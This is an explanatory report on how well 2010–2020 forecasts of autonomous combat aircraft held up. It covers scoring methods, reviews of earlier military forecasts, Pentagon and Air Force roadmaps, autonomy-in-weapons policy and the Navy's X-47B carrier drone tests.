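# How accurate were forecasts about autonomous combat aircraft made between 2010 and 2020?

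## What was being forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons or other combat equipment, and whose software makes at least some flying and tactical decisions without moment-to-moment human control. Between 2010 and 2020, military planners, researchers, campaigners, journalists and businesspeople published many predictions about when such aircraft would appear and how much of a fighter pilot's work they would take over. By December 2026, those predictions could be checked against events. Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, reported in June that the US Air Force had cleared its first uncrewed fighters for production. Some forecasters had expected this years earlier, and others much later. Whether a forecaster was right depends heavily on what they meant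 by "unmanned fighter" and what would have counted as its arrival.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

The MQ-9 Reaper, the US Air Force's main armed drone of the 2010s, is a remotely piloted aircraft. A pilot and a sensor operator control it by satellite link from a ground station, often thousands of miles away. They pick the route, watch the video, decide what is a target and release the weapon. If the link drops, the Reaper flies a route the crew loaded beforehand.

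That fallback is automation, in which software carries out a procedure that someone laid down in advance, such as holding a height, flying to a point or landing on a runway. Software is autonomous when it has to choose between courses of action in a situation that nobody scripted. The boundary is blurry, since every choice a program makes follows from its code or its training. A workable test is to call an aircraft autonomous if a person set its goal but the software decided what it did next.

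A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and takes tasks from that fighter's pilot. The pilot is busy flying and cannot steer a second aircraft by hand, so the instructions are broad, such as "search that patch of sky". The wingman's software then works out the path, the spacing, when to switch the radar on and what to do if an enemy fighter turns towards it. Engineers call this software mission autonomy and keep it distinct from the software that holds the aircraft steady. The US Air Force pays for mission autonomy under separate contracts (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*).

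Autonomy also comes in degrees. Pentagon planners in the 2000s used a ten-step scale that ran from remote guidance to fully autonomous swarms. A coarser scheme, common in debates about weapons, covers only the decision to shoot. A person is "in the loop" if the aircraft cannot fire without that person's approval, "on the loop" if the person supervises and can call the attack off, and "out of the loop" if neither is true. The same aircraft can rate very differently under the two schemes. A wingman that plans its own interception but holds fire until a human agrees has a lot of autonomy in flying and none over its weapons. Forecasts of "autonomous fighters" often don't specify which kind of autonomy is meant. A forecast that "drones will replace pilots" is even vaguer, because someone could count the Reaper as fulfilling it.

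### Five events, one sentence

Suppose someone wrote in 2012 that there would be "unmanned fighters by 2020". That forecast could be judged by any of five events, which forecasts often fail to distinguish. The verdicts below are for the United States at the end of 2020.

| Event | What has to happen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation win | Software beats a human fighter pilot in a simulator | True: it happened in August 2020 |
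| First flight | An uncrewed combat aircraft flies, usually as a demonstrator | True: the XQ-58A Valkyrie flew in March 2019 |
| Weapons test | The aircraft releases a weapon on a test range | True for a bomb, which the X-45A dropped in 2004; false for an air-to-air missile |
| Production order | An armed service signs a contract for aircraft that combat units will use | False: the order came in June 2026 |
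| Fielding | A military unit that can use the aircraft in operations receives it | False |

So the same four words are right or wrong depending on the row, and the rows can be many years apart. The X-45A dropped its bomb twenty-two years before the production order. The X-45A and the Valkyrie were both demonstrators, built to show that something could be done, with no commitment to buy more. A simulation win requires even less, since it needs no aircraft.

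An aircraft can count as "fielded" when only a test or experimental unit has it. Air forces often give new aircraft to such units first, but this adds nothing to what the service could do in a war. A stricter marker is initial operational capability, the date on which a service declares that a first unit can use the new system in operations. The word "fighter" is also ambiguous, because it covers both bombing a fixed target and shooting down another aircraft, which are quite different tasks.

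### Resolution criteria, calibration and the Brier score

The remedy is a resolution criterion, an observable fact that decides whether a forecast came true. "Uncrewed aircraft will transform air combat" lacks one. "By 31 December 2025 an operational US Air Force squadron will have received an uncrewed aircraft armed with air-to-air missiles" can be scored because it specifies the event, the owner and the date. Forecasters should fix the criterion before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards an admirer can too easily pick the first-flight row and a critic the fielding row.

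If forecasters also give probabilities, their calibration can be measured, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Measuring this takes dozens of forecasts. One failure at 70% doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because about three in ten such forecasts should fail.

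The usual way to put a number on a single forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

(p − o)²

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose that in 2015 one person gave a 70% chance that the US Air Force would field an autonomous fighter by 2020, and another gave 20%. It did not, so the first scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the second 0.2² = 0.04. If it had, they would have scored 0.09 and 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject.

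Squaring the error means that a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating in either direction. If the real chance of an event is r and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals r. Good calibration alone is not enough for a good score. If 20 out of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but averages 0.16, while one who can tell which 20 will happen scores close to zero.

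Forecasts about military technology seldom state a probability. They usually say that something "could" or "is likely to" happen, or just give a date. A scorer can treat such a forecast as 100% certain, so that it scores 0 if it came true and 1 if it didn't, or can guess the probability the forecaster had in mind. The first method is harsh on forecasters who hedged, and the second mostly scores a number the scorer made up.

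### How earlier military forecasts fared

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took the first route. Both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They gathered predictions about 2020 from a think-tank report, a news magazine feature, the US Army's "Army After Next" project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a military adventure novel, nearly all of it from the 1990s. They reduced these to 81 statements and removed the hedges, so that "it is possible, if research goes well, that X" became "X will be available by 2020". Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the Army, then scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with between four and ten of them scoring each statement. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view and gave extra weight to whoever knew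 the field best.

The average mark was 0.76, which is high for forecasts that looked 20 or more years ahead, and the resolution criterion is part of the reason. A statement counted as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in operational use "even if experimental". Kott and Perconti chose not to count how widely systems were fielded, arguing that this depends on military need and is a poor guide to the technology. That is a reasonable choice for a research laboratory, but it means a forecast of autonomous fighters could be marked entirely true even if no air force had bought one.

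They cite an older study, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, which found that only 14% of technology forecasts were successful at horizons of eleven years or more. But Fye's team required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. The difference in scoring rules must explain some of the gap between 14% and 76%, but it is hard to say how much.

The average also hides a split. Statements about gathering and handling information did much better than statements about moving, protecting and destroying things:

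| Category | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Platforms, such as vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The 38 information statements averaged 0.87 and the 43 physical ones 0.65. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti report a significance level of 0.0044 if half-true statements count as hits and 0.035 if they do not. They also cite Richard Albright's 2002 review of forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications had come true, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to the long, steady trends in cost and capability that forecasters could already extend in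 computing.

An autonomous combat aircraft belongs to both groups, because its mission autonomy is information technology but its airframe, engine and missiles are not. If the pattern holds here, people should have predicted what the software could do more accurately than when squadrons would have the aircraft. The 0.76 figure does not apply to autonomous combat aircraft, though, because Kott and Perconti knew ground warfare best and left out technologies used only in air or naval operations.

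There are two more reasons not to rely on that number. The study doesn't count technologies that appeared by 2020 without any of the forecasters predicting them, which Kott and Perconti themselves call its most profound limitation. The results are also less impressive as Brier scores. If the 81 statements are treated as certain predictions, they score 0.19 when half-true counts as a hit and 0.27 when it counts as a miss. The second score is worse than answering 50% every time. This treatment is unfair to the original writers, who had often hedged, but it shows how much the hedges mattered.

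O'Hanlon also reviewed his own 2000 book, which supplied 33 of the statements in Kott and Perconti's review, so the two reviews overlap considerably. The book sorted 29 military technologies by how fast he expected them to change up to 2020. "Moderate" meant improvements of up to a couple of tens of per cent, "high" meant about 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they could not previously attempt. He rated only computer hardware and computer software "revolutionary", eight technologies "high", and the other 19 "moderate". In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) gave these forecasts an A-minus, while acknowledging that the grade might draw objections.

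In his revised table, 19 of the 29 ratings stand, but 17 of those are for technologies such as ships, fuels and armour, where he correctly expected no great change. The other two are the computer ratings. All eight "high" ratings were wrong: seven of those technologies, including chemical sensors and laser communications, advanced more slowly than he had predicted, and the eighth was robotics, which he now thinks should have been "revolutionary". Predicting that most technologies will change slowly is a good strategy and often correct, but it works least well for the few technologies that people most want to know about.

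O'Hanlon explains that he misjudged robotics because he examined technologies one at a time, and so underrated what small, cheap computers would do once engineers put them into everything else. He also could not have foreseen the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001, which gave the US military urgent reasons to arm and improve its drones. He concludes that the hard part of forecasting is generally predicting how military organisations will respond to an opportunity that takes several steps to exploit. The success he has in mind is mostly that of remotely piloted aircraft, which were in demand because of two wars. There was no similar demand for autonomous fighters in the 2010s, because the enemies of the time had no effective air force.

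A companion paper, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (O'Hanlon, 2018), applied the same method to the next two decades and added ten technologies to the list. O'Hanlon expected robotics and computing to keep advancing quickly, alongside breakthroughs in artificial intelligence. He also thought it likely that some robots would get the authority to decide when to use force, because combat would be too fast for a person to approve each shot. Someone could write a resolution criterion for that prediction, but his overall verdict, that the changes "may or may not add up to a revolution", is harder to score.

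### The timetable the decade inherited

Forecasters in 2010 already had an official forecast to consider. In August 2005 the Pentagon had published the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030*, which set out what uncrewed aircraft would do and when. One chart showed them starting to take over work from the F-15 and F-16 fighters in 2020–25. The timing surprised people who followed the subject, and *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine remarked that unmanned air combat had seemed much further off.

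The chart was the end of a sequence that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005) set out in full. Uncrewed aircraft would take on enemy air defences by 2010, fly strikes deep into defended territory by 2015, and refuel other aircraft by 2020. They would fly their first fighter missions in 2020–25, then take on transport and the work of the F-22 by 2030. The argument for robot pilots rested largely on processor speed. The roadmap put the human brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and forecast that computers would match it in about 2015 and that a processor of that power would cost around $10,000 by 2030. Robot pilots would download their training in seconds. The computing forecasts held up rather well, as Albright's pattern would suggest. Chips of roughly that speed were on sale at roughly that price before 2020, but there was still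 no squadron of robot fighters.

Air Force leaders had doubts from the start. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman told a seminar that removing the pilot from a full-sized aircraft saved little money, because the savings were spent on secure links to control it. General John Jumper, then about to retire as the service's chief, did not want to hand air-to-air combat to machines until they had proved as good as trained pilots.

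Such a timetable is hard to score because the Pentagon, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the outcome. A date in one of its roadmaps is partly a prediction about engineering and partly a statement of what it would like to buy. Funding the programme helps the prediction come true. If the Pentagon cancels the programme, the prediction fails and nobody learns whether the engineers could have met the date. Officials also have a motive for optimism, since a near date helps to win money from Congress. Targets can also change because of a decision, without any news about the technology. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reported a US Air Force target for loyal wingmen that was higher than in its recent plans.

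Dyke Weatherington, the deputy head of the Pentagon's planning task force for uncrewed aircraft, told reporters in 2005 that the roadmap was "not a budget document" and did not direct "anybody to do anything", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its first goal was only to develop a joint uncrewed combat aircraft and assess it "for potential fielding". The early entries in the timetable depended on that aircraft, the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System. In early 2006, about six months after the roadmap came out, the Pentagon ended the joint programme and passed what remained to the Navy. The timetable's window for the first fighter missions closed at the end of 2025, half a year before the Air Force placed its production order.

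## The Pentagon and Air Force roadmaps, 2009 to 2018

In May 2009, three years after the Pentagon ended its joint programme, the Air Force published its own timetable, the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*. It stayed in force until February 2014, so anyone writing about autonomous fighters early in the decade could look up what the service expected. By August 2018 the Air Force and the Pentagon had issued six more relevant documents.

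In these documents, every forecast of a new combat aircraft that was due by December 2026 failed. A surprising number of others can't be checked, because the planners left out the year, the event, or both.

### One airframe for nearly every job

The 2009 planners did not really forecast a robot fighter. They wanted a few standard airframes in different sizes, into which ground crews could plug whatever sensors and weapons a mission needed. The "fighter sized" one was the MQ-M, which the U.S. Air Force hoped to have by 2020 and then to improve in three steps:

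| Version | What it would do |
|---|---|
| MQ-Ma | Strike targets, support ground troops and jam radars, with partial autonomy and a "first level" of loyal wingman |
| MQ-Mb | Attack air defences, take fuel in mid-air, and fly in swarms under one pilot's command |
| MQ-Mc | Defend against enemy aircraft and missiles, and carry out strategic attacks |

Only the MQ-Mc would have had the fighter's traditional job of stopping enemy aircraft, and it has the loosest date of the three. The heading over the whole family reads "2020 to 2047". The text gives the second and third versions no year of their own, and a chart running from "today" to fiscal year 2047 simply puts the MQ-Mc last. That leaves a window about 27 years wide. (The US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2047 ends in September 2047.)

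The planners distinguished the loyal wingman from a swarm, in which one operator monitors a group of partly autonomous aircraft that share out the tasks. A loyal wingman would accompany a crewed aircraft to scout, bomb, attack air defences and control very small drones. It would also fly offensive counter-air missions, which means going after the enemy's air force rather than waiting for it to attack, and serve as a weapons "mule", adding to the missiles and bombs available to whoever was shooting.

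This description fits the aircraft that the Air Force cleared for production in June 2026, which are loyal wingmen in much the same sense. The plan's timing was poor, however. The MQ-Ma's "first level" of loyal wingman implies a date of about 2020. The loyal wingman first appears in the plan's chart for fiscal years 2015 to 2025, though the text gives no equivalent period. Both periods had ended before the production order.

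Under the plan, the aircraft of 2020 would have a standard weapons connection that accepted air-to-air missiles, and the wingman's missions would include offensive counter-air from the start. Defensive counter-air, however, had to wait for the MQ-Mc. The planners did not explain the delay. Perhaps an early wingman would carry missiles for a nearby human pilot who chose the targets, while the MQ-Mc would have to defend an area of sky with much less help. If so, someone quoting the plan in 2010 could have used either its early date for a robot that carries air-to-air missiles or its very late date for a robot that can be trusted to fight with them.

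The large, "tanker sized" aircraft also had a 2020 date. The Air Force imagined a single airframe, the MQ-L, taking over the work of its big crewed aircraft, with one pilot directing several MQ-Ls, but it never bought one.

The last window, labelled "full autonomy", covers fiscal years 2025 to 2047. It includes automatic target engagement, swarming, automatic aerial refuelling, automated maintenance and hypersonic flight. The planners thought that by 2047 machines would act on what they observed within millionths or billionths of a second, and that people would increasingly monitor decisions instead of making them. The window opened in October 2024 and has more than twenty years left.

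All these dates depended on ten stated assumptions, including that industry would deliver the technology in time and that the Air Force could afford the plan. The dates were therefore conditional forecasts, although people who cite dates from official documents rarely mention the conditions.

### What became of the MQ-X

The Air Force expected the MQ-X, a successor to the Reaper, to be a step toward the MQ-M. At first it wanted to field the MQ-X quickly and have it share a lot with its existing aircraft. The work was running late by 2009, but the planners saw an advantage in the delay, because the longer the MQ-X took, the more of the MQ-Ma's features they could build into it.

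Adding features to a delayed project is risky. A quick successor to the Reaper needs little new technology, but engineers must develop and test each feature borrowed from a more ambitious aircraft. This delays the project further and makes it more likely to be cut when money runs short. The Air Force dropped the MQ-X in 2012 without having built one. It is hard to say how much the plan's growing ambition contributed, because defence budgets were falling anyway.

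The Reaper was also good enough for the wars of the time. According to the U.S. Air Force, it was already assigned to fill in for 250 older fighters that the service planned to retire early. A remotely piloted drone was therefore taking over fighters' work in 2009, and its success reduced the pressure to replace it with a more autonomous aircraft. The Air Force kept buying Reapers for years and was still flying them in December 2026. It never ordered an aircraft under the MQ-M name.

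### Permission to fire

In their most distant forecasts, the 2009 planners said that political and military leaders would have to settle the legal and ethical questions before a machine could make lethal decisions. The U.S. Air Force's questions included whether machines should have this ability at all, in what circumstances, who would be responsible for mistakes, and what limits to set. It wanted answers soon so that they could guide the engineers. Commanders would then choose how much autonomy to allow for each type of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for people. A person could override the machine at any moment.

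Two years later the Pentagon was more cautious. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) sorted autonomy into four levels:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | A person makes all the decisions |
| 2. Human delegated | The vehicle handles functions such as engine control once a person switches them on |
| 3. Human supervised | The system can start actions by itself, within tasks that a person has set |
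| 4. Fully autonomous | A person sets the goals, and the system works out the tasks and performs them |

Every armed drone of the time was at level 1 for firing weapons. Some defensive weapons on ships and bases had had a level 3 mode for decades. For uncrewed vehicles, however, people would continue to decide whether to use force and choose individual targets "for the foreseeable future". This is partly a forecast and partly a statement of policy, and no event could prove it wrong, since the foreseeable future has no set end.

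In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a standing rule on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive allows autonomous weapons, though it is often mistaken for a ban. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most weapons that would select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding. A weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected does not need this extra approval.

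The next roadmap, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), cites the directive in one sentence, as the policy that applies to armed platforms. It focuses more on which activities suit which level of automation, using landing as an example. Most of the military's uncrewed aircraft already landed themselves under a person's supervision, with fewer accidents and less training than when people did the flying. That is a good argument for automating landings but a weaker one for automating combat, where targets can move and the enemy may try to deceive the aircraft.

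For loyal wingmen, the directive mostly met the condition from 2009. A wingman that waits for a person to pick the target can easily comply with the rule, so a lack of permission explains little about why no squadron had wingmen by 2020. Permission could matter much more for automatic target engagement, which the Air Force expected between 2025 and 2047, because approval may depend on arguments that engineers cannot settle.

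### Testing software that learns

The 2011 roadmap raises a harder technical problem, how to know whether the software is safe to use. It argues roughly that engineers can write down in advance what the aircraft should do in every case in a simple setting, but not in combat, where there are too many cases and the enemy is trying to create new ones. The software therefore has to adapt, and perhaps to learn. But the more freely it adapts, the harder it is to predict, and a commander who cannot predict what an aircraft will do has little reason to trust it.

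Testing was supposed to supply that trust, but the existing methods came from crewed aviation, where software is smaller and does the same thing each time. The U.S. Department of Defense expected that without new methods it would face either extreme cost growth or limits on what it could field. Its planners also warned that software that excels at one problem may "fail, and fail badly" on a slightly different one. They wanted opposing teams to probe for such failures in realistic conditions, and they wanted safeguards against the failures that nobody found.

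This warning has held up better than any of the predicted dates. It also explains how official planners could be impressed by software and still expect a long wait for the aircraft. A simulation win shows that a program can perform well under the conditions of the contest, but the planners were asking about conditions that nobody had thought to include.

*Autonomous Horizons*, published in 2015 by the office of Mica Endsley, the Air Force's chief scientist, approached the problem from the pilot's side. It described an "automation conundrum", in which people pay less attention to an automatic system as it becomes more reliable, and so are less able to take over when it goes wrong. For example, a pilot who has ignored an autonomous wingman for forty minutes because it was behaving perfectly would struggle to correct it in five seconds. The report proposed designing systems in which people and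 machines work as a team, with each able to follow what the other is doing and tasks passing between them as conditions change.

*Autonomous Horizons* is mainly about design and adds few dated forecasts. It suggests, though, that keeping a human in charge may be less safe and less easy than it seems. If the conundrum is real, a pilot who must approve a wingman's decision to fire needs enough spare attention to judge it sensibly.

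### Why helicopters came first

Much of the official interest in autonomy was in saving labour, not in air combat. The Air Force was working towards 65 round-the-clock drone patrols, and the U.S. Department of Defense reported that these required 1,750 pilots, or about 27 for each patrol. Planners who want to save labour will first automate the dull work of flying to the patrol area, landing, and watching hours of video, which does little to bring an autonomous fighter closer.

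The Army was the service making progress on teaming crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In a September 2010 exercise, crews of Apache attack helicopters controlled three types of drone. The Army planned to start fielding a new version of the Apache in 2012 that would let the front-seat crew member watch a drone's video, steer its camera and redirect its flight. The Army later used Apaches this way, so its plan was one of the better official forecasts about teaming.

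Teaming worked on the Apache because the helicopter carries two people, so one can fly while the other manages the drone from the front seat. The 2011 planners acknowledged that controlling a drone then required a dedicated crew member, and they described one person flying an aircraft while controlling several uncrewed vehicles as a "far-term" issue. The Army could therefore begin teaming before mission autonomy was ready, but the F-22 and F-35 have a single seat and need that autonomy first.

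Elsewhere in the same document the planners were more hopeful, writing that near-term investment in automated refuelling, data links and autonomy would enable loyal wingman operations. They gave no year in the text, but a chart shows an "Unmanned Wingman" on a timeline running from 2011 to "2025+". It is unclear from the chart whether the label means a demonstration or a squadron, and only a demonstration happened.

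The roadmap also includes fictional scenarios set in the 2030s. In one, rebels off the coast of Africa launch a Russian-designed drone armed with short-range air-to-air missiles to hunt other aircraft. The Pentagon could therefore imagine a fairly modest opponent using a drone in air combat within about twenty years. The roadmap presents the scenarios as illustrations, not requirements, and the 2030s have not arrived, so this one cannot yet be judged right or wrong.

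### An imagined battle in 2020

The FY2013 roadmap has a scenario with a much nearer date, 2020. An invented country called Norachi expels United Nations nuclear inspectors and prepares to sell material for weapons of mass destruction. Norachi has surface-to-air missiles, sophisticated jammers and fairly modern fighters. American drones watch its ports and roads for days. A small one shaped like a bird sits on a power line, drawing electricity from it and sending back pictures.

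The U.S. Department of Defense describes a scenario in which the United States launches an attack from an aircraft carrier when a convoy leaves a storage site. An F-35 acts as a "command ship" for uncrewed aircraft that jam radars, relay messages and support the strike. The force enters defended airspace and stops the convoy, and uncrewed transport aircraft carry away its dangerous cargo.

Nothing like that attack was possible in 2020. The F-35 existed, but no operational unit had uncrewed jets for it to command, and the Navy had turned its planned armed carrier drone into a tanker. The planners had written only that such capabilities "might be possible". Kott and Perconti's method would remove that hedge and score the scenario as a prediction for 2020, and the scenario would score badly. This seems a little harsh on a piece of fiction, but the document came out in January 2014, and six years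 is very little time to develop, buy and field a new combat aircraft, let alone several types that work together. Officials who run the buying process were well placed to know that.

The roadmap's time periods are imprecise in other places too. The planners defined "near term" as within five years, "middle term" as five to ten, and "long term" as ten years or more. But the headings in the autonomy chapter put the middle term at 2017 to 2022 and the long term at "beyond 2020". Something that arrived in 2021 would fall into both, and the long term has no end date.

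The planners hoped for a move from autonomous "execution" to autonomous "performance", which is close to the difference between automation and autonomy. If the target has moved, an aircraft that executes its mission still flies to the original location, while one that performs its mission searches for the target. This distinction clearly describes what a loyal wingman needs, but unfortunately the planners didn't tie it to an observable event.

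The same document shows why the aircraft were not about to arrive. The Pentagon had requested $1.3 billion less to develop and buy uncrewed aircraft in fiscal 2014 than the year before, a cut of about a third, and had put off many future projects. The planners also wrote that "there are no requirements for unmanned systems within the Joint force". They meant that commanders ask for a task to be done, such as jamming a radar, and an uncrewed aircraft has to compete with every other way of doing it, which in 2014 included existing crewed jets.

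In an undated remark in the roadmap, the planners suggested building a fleet of cheap, disposable aircraft that would survive as a force through numbers rather than expensive armour or stealth. Neither the MQ-M nor the MQ-X had been conceived that way. The suggestion looks rather good in hindsight, because the later American wingmen are closer to it than to the multi-purpose MQ-M of 2009, although they cost much more than "disposable" suggests.

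### From a plan to a vision

In February 2014 the U.S. Air Force replaced the Flight Plan with *RPA Vector* (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft). The Air Force had presented the 2009 document as "an actionable plan", but it called the new one "a visionary document" that would look beyond tight budgets to what technology might allow between 2013 and 2038. The planners acknowledged that they were balancing the aims of 2009 against limited resources. The Flight Plan's assumption about money, one of ten it made, had failed within five years.

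The U.S. Air Force still wanted a next-generation aircraft that could fly many kinds of mission, cope with bad weather and operate in defended airspace. The roadmap has separate headings for counter-air, attacks on air defences and even nuclear strike. The planners appear to have expected the new aircraft in around 2030, and wingmen fully integrated with crewed aircraft in 15 to 20 years, or roughly 2029 to 2034. These dates are approximate, and an outsider could not check whether the wingmen were "fully integrated".

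The last document in the series, the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* for fiscal years 2017 to 2042, came out in August 2018. A chart in it places an armed wingman or "teammate", with a human deciding whether to engage, between 2029 and 2042.

These are the main claims and where they stood in December 2026:

| Document | Claim | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Plan (2009) | MQ-M in service with a first level of loyal wingman | By 2020 (text) | Missed; the Air Force dropped the MQ-X in 2012 and bought no MQ-M |
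| Flight Plan | Loyal wingman | Fiscal 2015–25 (chart) | Missed as fielding; a demonstrator flew in 2019 |
| Flight Plan | MQ-L does the work of large crewed aircraft | By 2020 (text) | Missed |
| Flight Plan | A version of the MQ-M refuels other aircraft | Around 2030 (text) | Open, but the MQ-M does not exist |
| Flight Plan | MQ-Mc defends against aircraft and missiles | Between 2020 and 2047 (heading and chart) | Open, but the MQ-Mc does not exist |
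| Flight Plan | Full autonomy, including automatic target engagement | Fiscal 2025–47 (text) | Open |
| FY2011 roadmap | People keep the decision to use force | "Foreseeable future" (text) | Has no end date |
| FY2011 roadmap | "Unmanned Wingman" | On a timeline from 2011 to "2025+" (chart) | Too vague to score |
| FY2013 roadmap | An F-35 leads uncrewed aircraft in a strike | 2020 (fictional scenario) | Did not happen |
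| RPA Vector (2014) | Next-generation aircraft | Around 2030 (approximate) | Open |
| RPA Vector | Wingmen fully integrated with crewed aircraft | About 2029–34 (approximate) | Open |
| FY2017 roadmap (2018) | Armed wingman, with a human deciding to engage | 2029–42 (chart) | Window has not started; first production order in June 2026 |

### Did the official dates slip?

The 2009 roadmap forecast the wingman for 2020, eleven years away. The 2018 roadmap forecast it for 2029 or later, at least eleven years away. Meanwhile, the technology was advancing faster. The Valkyrie demonstrator first flew seven months after the 2018 roadmap came out, and software beat a fighter pilot in a simulator the following year. Together, these dates seem to suggest that the planners lost confidence when they should have been gaining it.

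Some of this slippage occurred because the Air Force cancelled the programme that was supposed to lead to the MQ-M, and funding for uncrewed aircraft fell sharply. Given these setbacks, any planner would have moved the date after 2012, regardless of progress in computer science.

But the three documents give dates for different things. The date in the 2009 document is for a "first level" of loyal wingman, which might be little more than a drone that keeps formation and carries a jammer. The date in the 2014 document seems to be for full integration, and the one in the 2018 document is for an armed wingman. A planner could have believed all three forecasts at once, expecting simple wingmen in 2020, armed ones some time after 2029, and full integration at about the same time. The Air Force was also writing about aircraft, while the Pentagon's roadmaps cover land and sea vehicles too, so an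 armed "teammate" could just as well be a ground robot travelling with infantry.

Some of the slippage also comes from the format of the roadmaps. Each of the three Pentagon editions looks 25 years ahead from its own starting year. If planners divide that span into near, middle and far periods and always put armed wingmen in the last one, the date moves back a few years with every edition. The long term begins ten years out in the FY2013 roadmap, or about 2023, while the last period in the 2018 chart starts in 2029. The apparent six-year delay could therefore come entirely from planners repeating that armed wingmen were a long way off.

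The pattern of slipping dates is therefore weaker than it looks. The closest match is between the MQ-Ma, which would carry weapons and act as a basic wingman by 2020, and the armed wingman in the 2018 chart, but even these are hard to read as the same forecast. The date probably slipped somewhat, but the evidence is far too imprecise to support a figure of nine years, or of twenty-two if measured to the end of the later window.

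The 2009 forecast that a wingman would be fielded in 2020 was too early, even with the 30% margin that Fye's team used. That margin allows a little over three years, so a wingman fielded in 2023 would have counted as a correct forecast. The first production order did not come until 2026, and the aircraft still had to be fielded after that.

The 2018 forecast could instead prove too pessimistic, depending on which date is used to judge it. If the date is 2029, anything from late 2025 to 2032 counts as accurate under the same rule, and the Air Force has a good chance of fielding a wingman in that period. If the date is the middle of the forecast window, around 2035, a wingman fielded before 2030 would make the forecast too pessimistic. The chart shows a thirteen-year bar and doesn't indicate which date was intended.

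## The Navy's carrier strike drone

The Pentagon's FY2013 roadmap imagined a 2020 attack launched from an aircraft carrier, with an F-35 leading uncrewed aircraft. This seemed more plausible then than it does now, because the Navy had landed an uncrewed jet, Northrop Grumman's X-47B demonstrator, on a carrier six months before the roadmap came out. The X-47B passed nearly every test the Navy set it, and many people concluded that an armed, operational version would follow within a few years, but the Navy never bought one. In December 2026 the only carrier drone it had on order was a tanker, which it did not expect to put into service until 2029.

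The Navy wanted a carrier strike drone long before the X-47B. The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, traces the effort to 1999, when the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began work on an uncrewed combat aircraft for carriers. In 2000 Congress passed a law setting a goal that a third of the aircraft in the deep-strike force be uncrewed by 2010, but in 2010 the force had no uncrewed aircraft.

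### What the X-47B did by itself

On 14 May 2013, sailors launched an X-47B by catapult from the USS George H.W. Bush. On 10 July, it flew for 35 minutes from a naval air station in Maryland to the same ship, off the coast of Virginia, where its hook caught the steel cable that stops jets as they land. Sailors then launched it again, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

A human pilot lands on a carrier by watching a set of lights on the deck and listening to an officer who stands beside the landing area. The X-47B instead relied on precision relative GPS, according to NAVAIR, the command that develops the Navy's aircraft. Ordinary GPS can be off by a few metres, which is too much for landing on a short, moving deck. But two receivers that are close together and use the same satellites have nearly the same error, so subtracting one position from the other removes most of it. The ship sent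 its measurements to the aircraft by radio, and the flight computer used the difference between the two positions to steer for a touchdown point that moved with the deck. An operator on the ship used a mouse and keyboard to tell the aircraft when to begin its approach, and had no stick to fly it with.

Most of this was automation. The X-47B came closest to making a decision later the same day, after two successful landings. As it approached for a third, its software detected a fault in a navigation computer, and the aircraft diverted to an airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia. Engineers had written that rule in advance, but a sensible pilot would probably have done the same.

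In August 2014 the X-47B shared another carrier's deck and landing pattern with a crewed F/A-18. On 22 April 2015 it became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel in flight autonomously. It had to insert a probe into a basket at the end of the tanker's hose and hold its position while it took on about 4,000 pounds of fuel.

The Navy used the X-47B to test whether an uncrewed jet could operate from a carrier, which many naval aviators had doubted. The aircraft had two internal weapons bays but dropped nothing from them, and it carried no sensors for finding targets or software for choosing and attacking them. The tests therefore produced almost no evidence about whether it could find a mobile missile launcher, decide that the launcher was real, and get past the defences around it.

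### What people expected to follow

In a company release that Microwave Journal reprinted, Captain Jaime Engdahl, the Navy's programme manager, said the landing showed "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that tailless uncrewed aircraft could "integrate seamlessly" with a carrier. This was a strong claim given that one of the day's three attempts ended at an airfield ashore, although diverting was a safe response to a fault.

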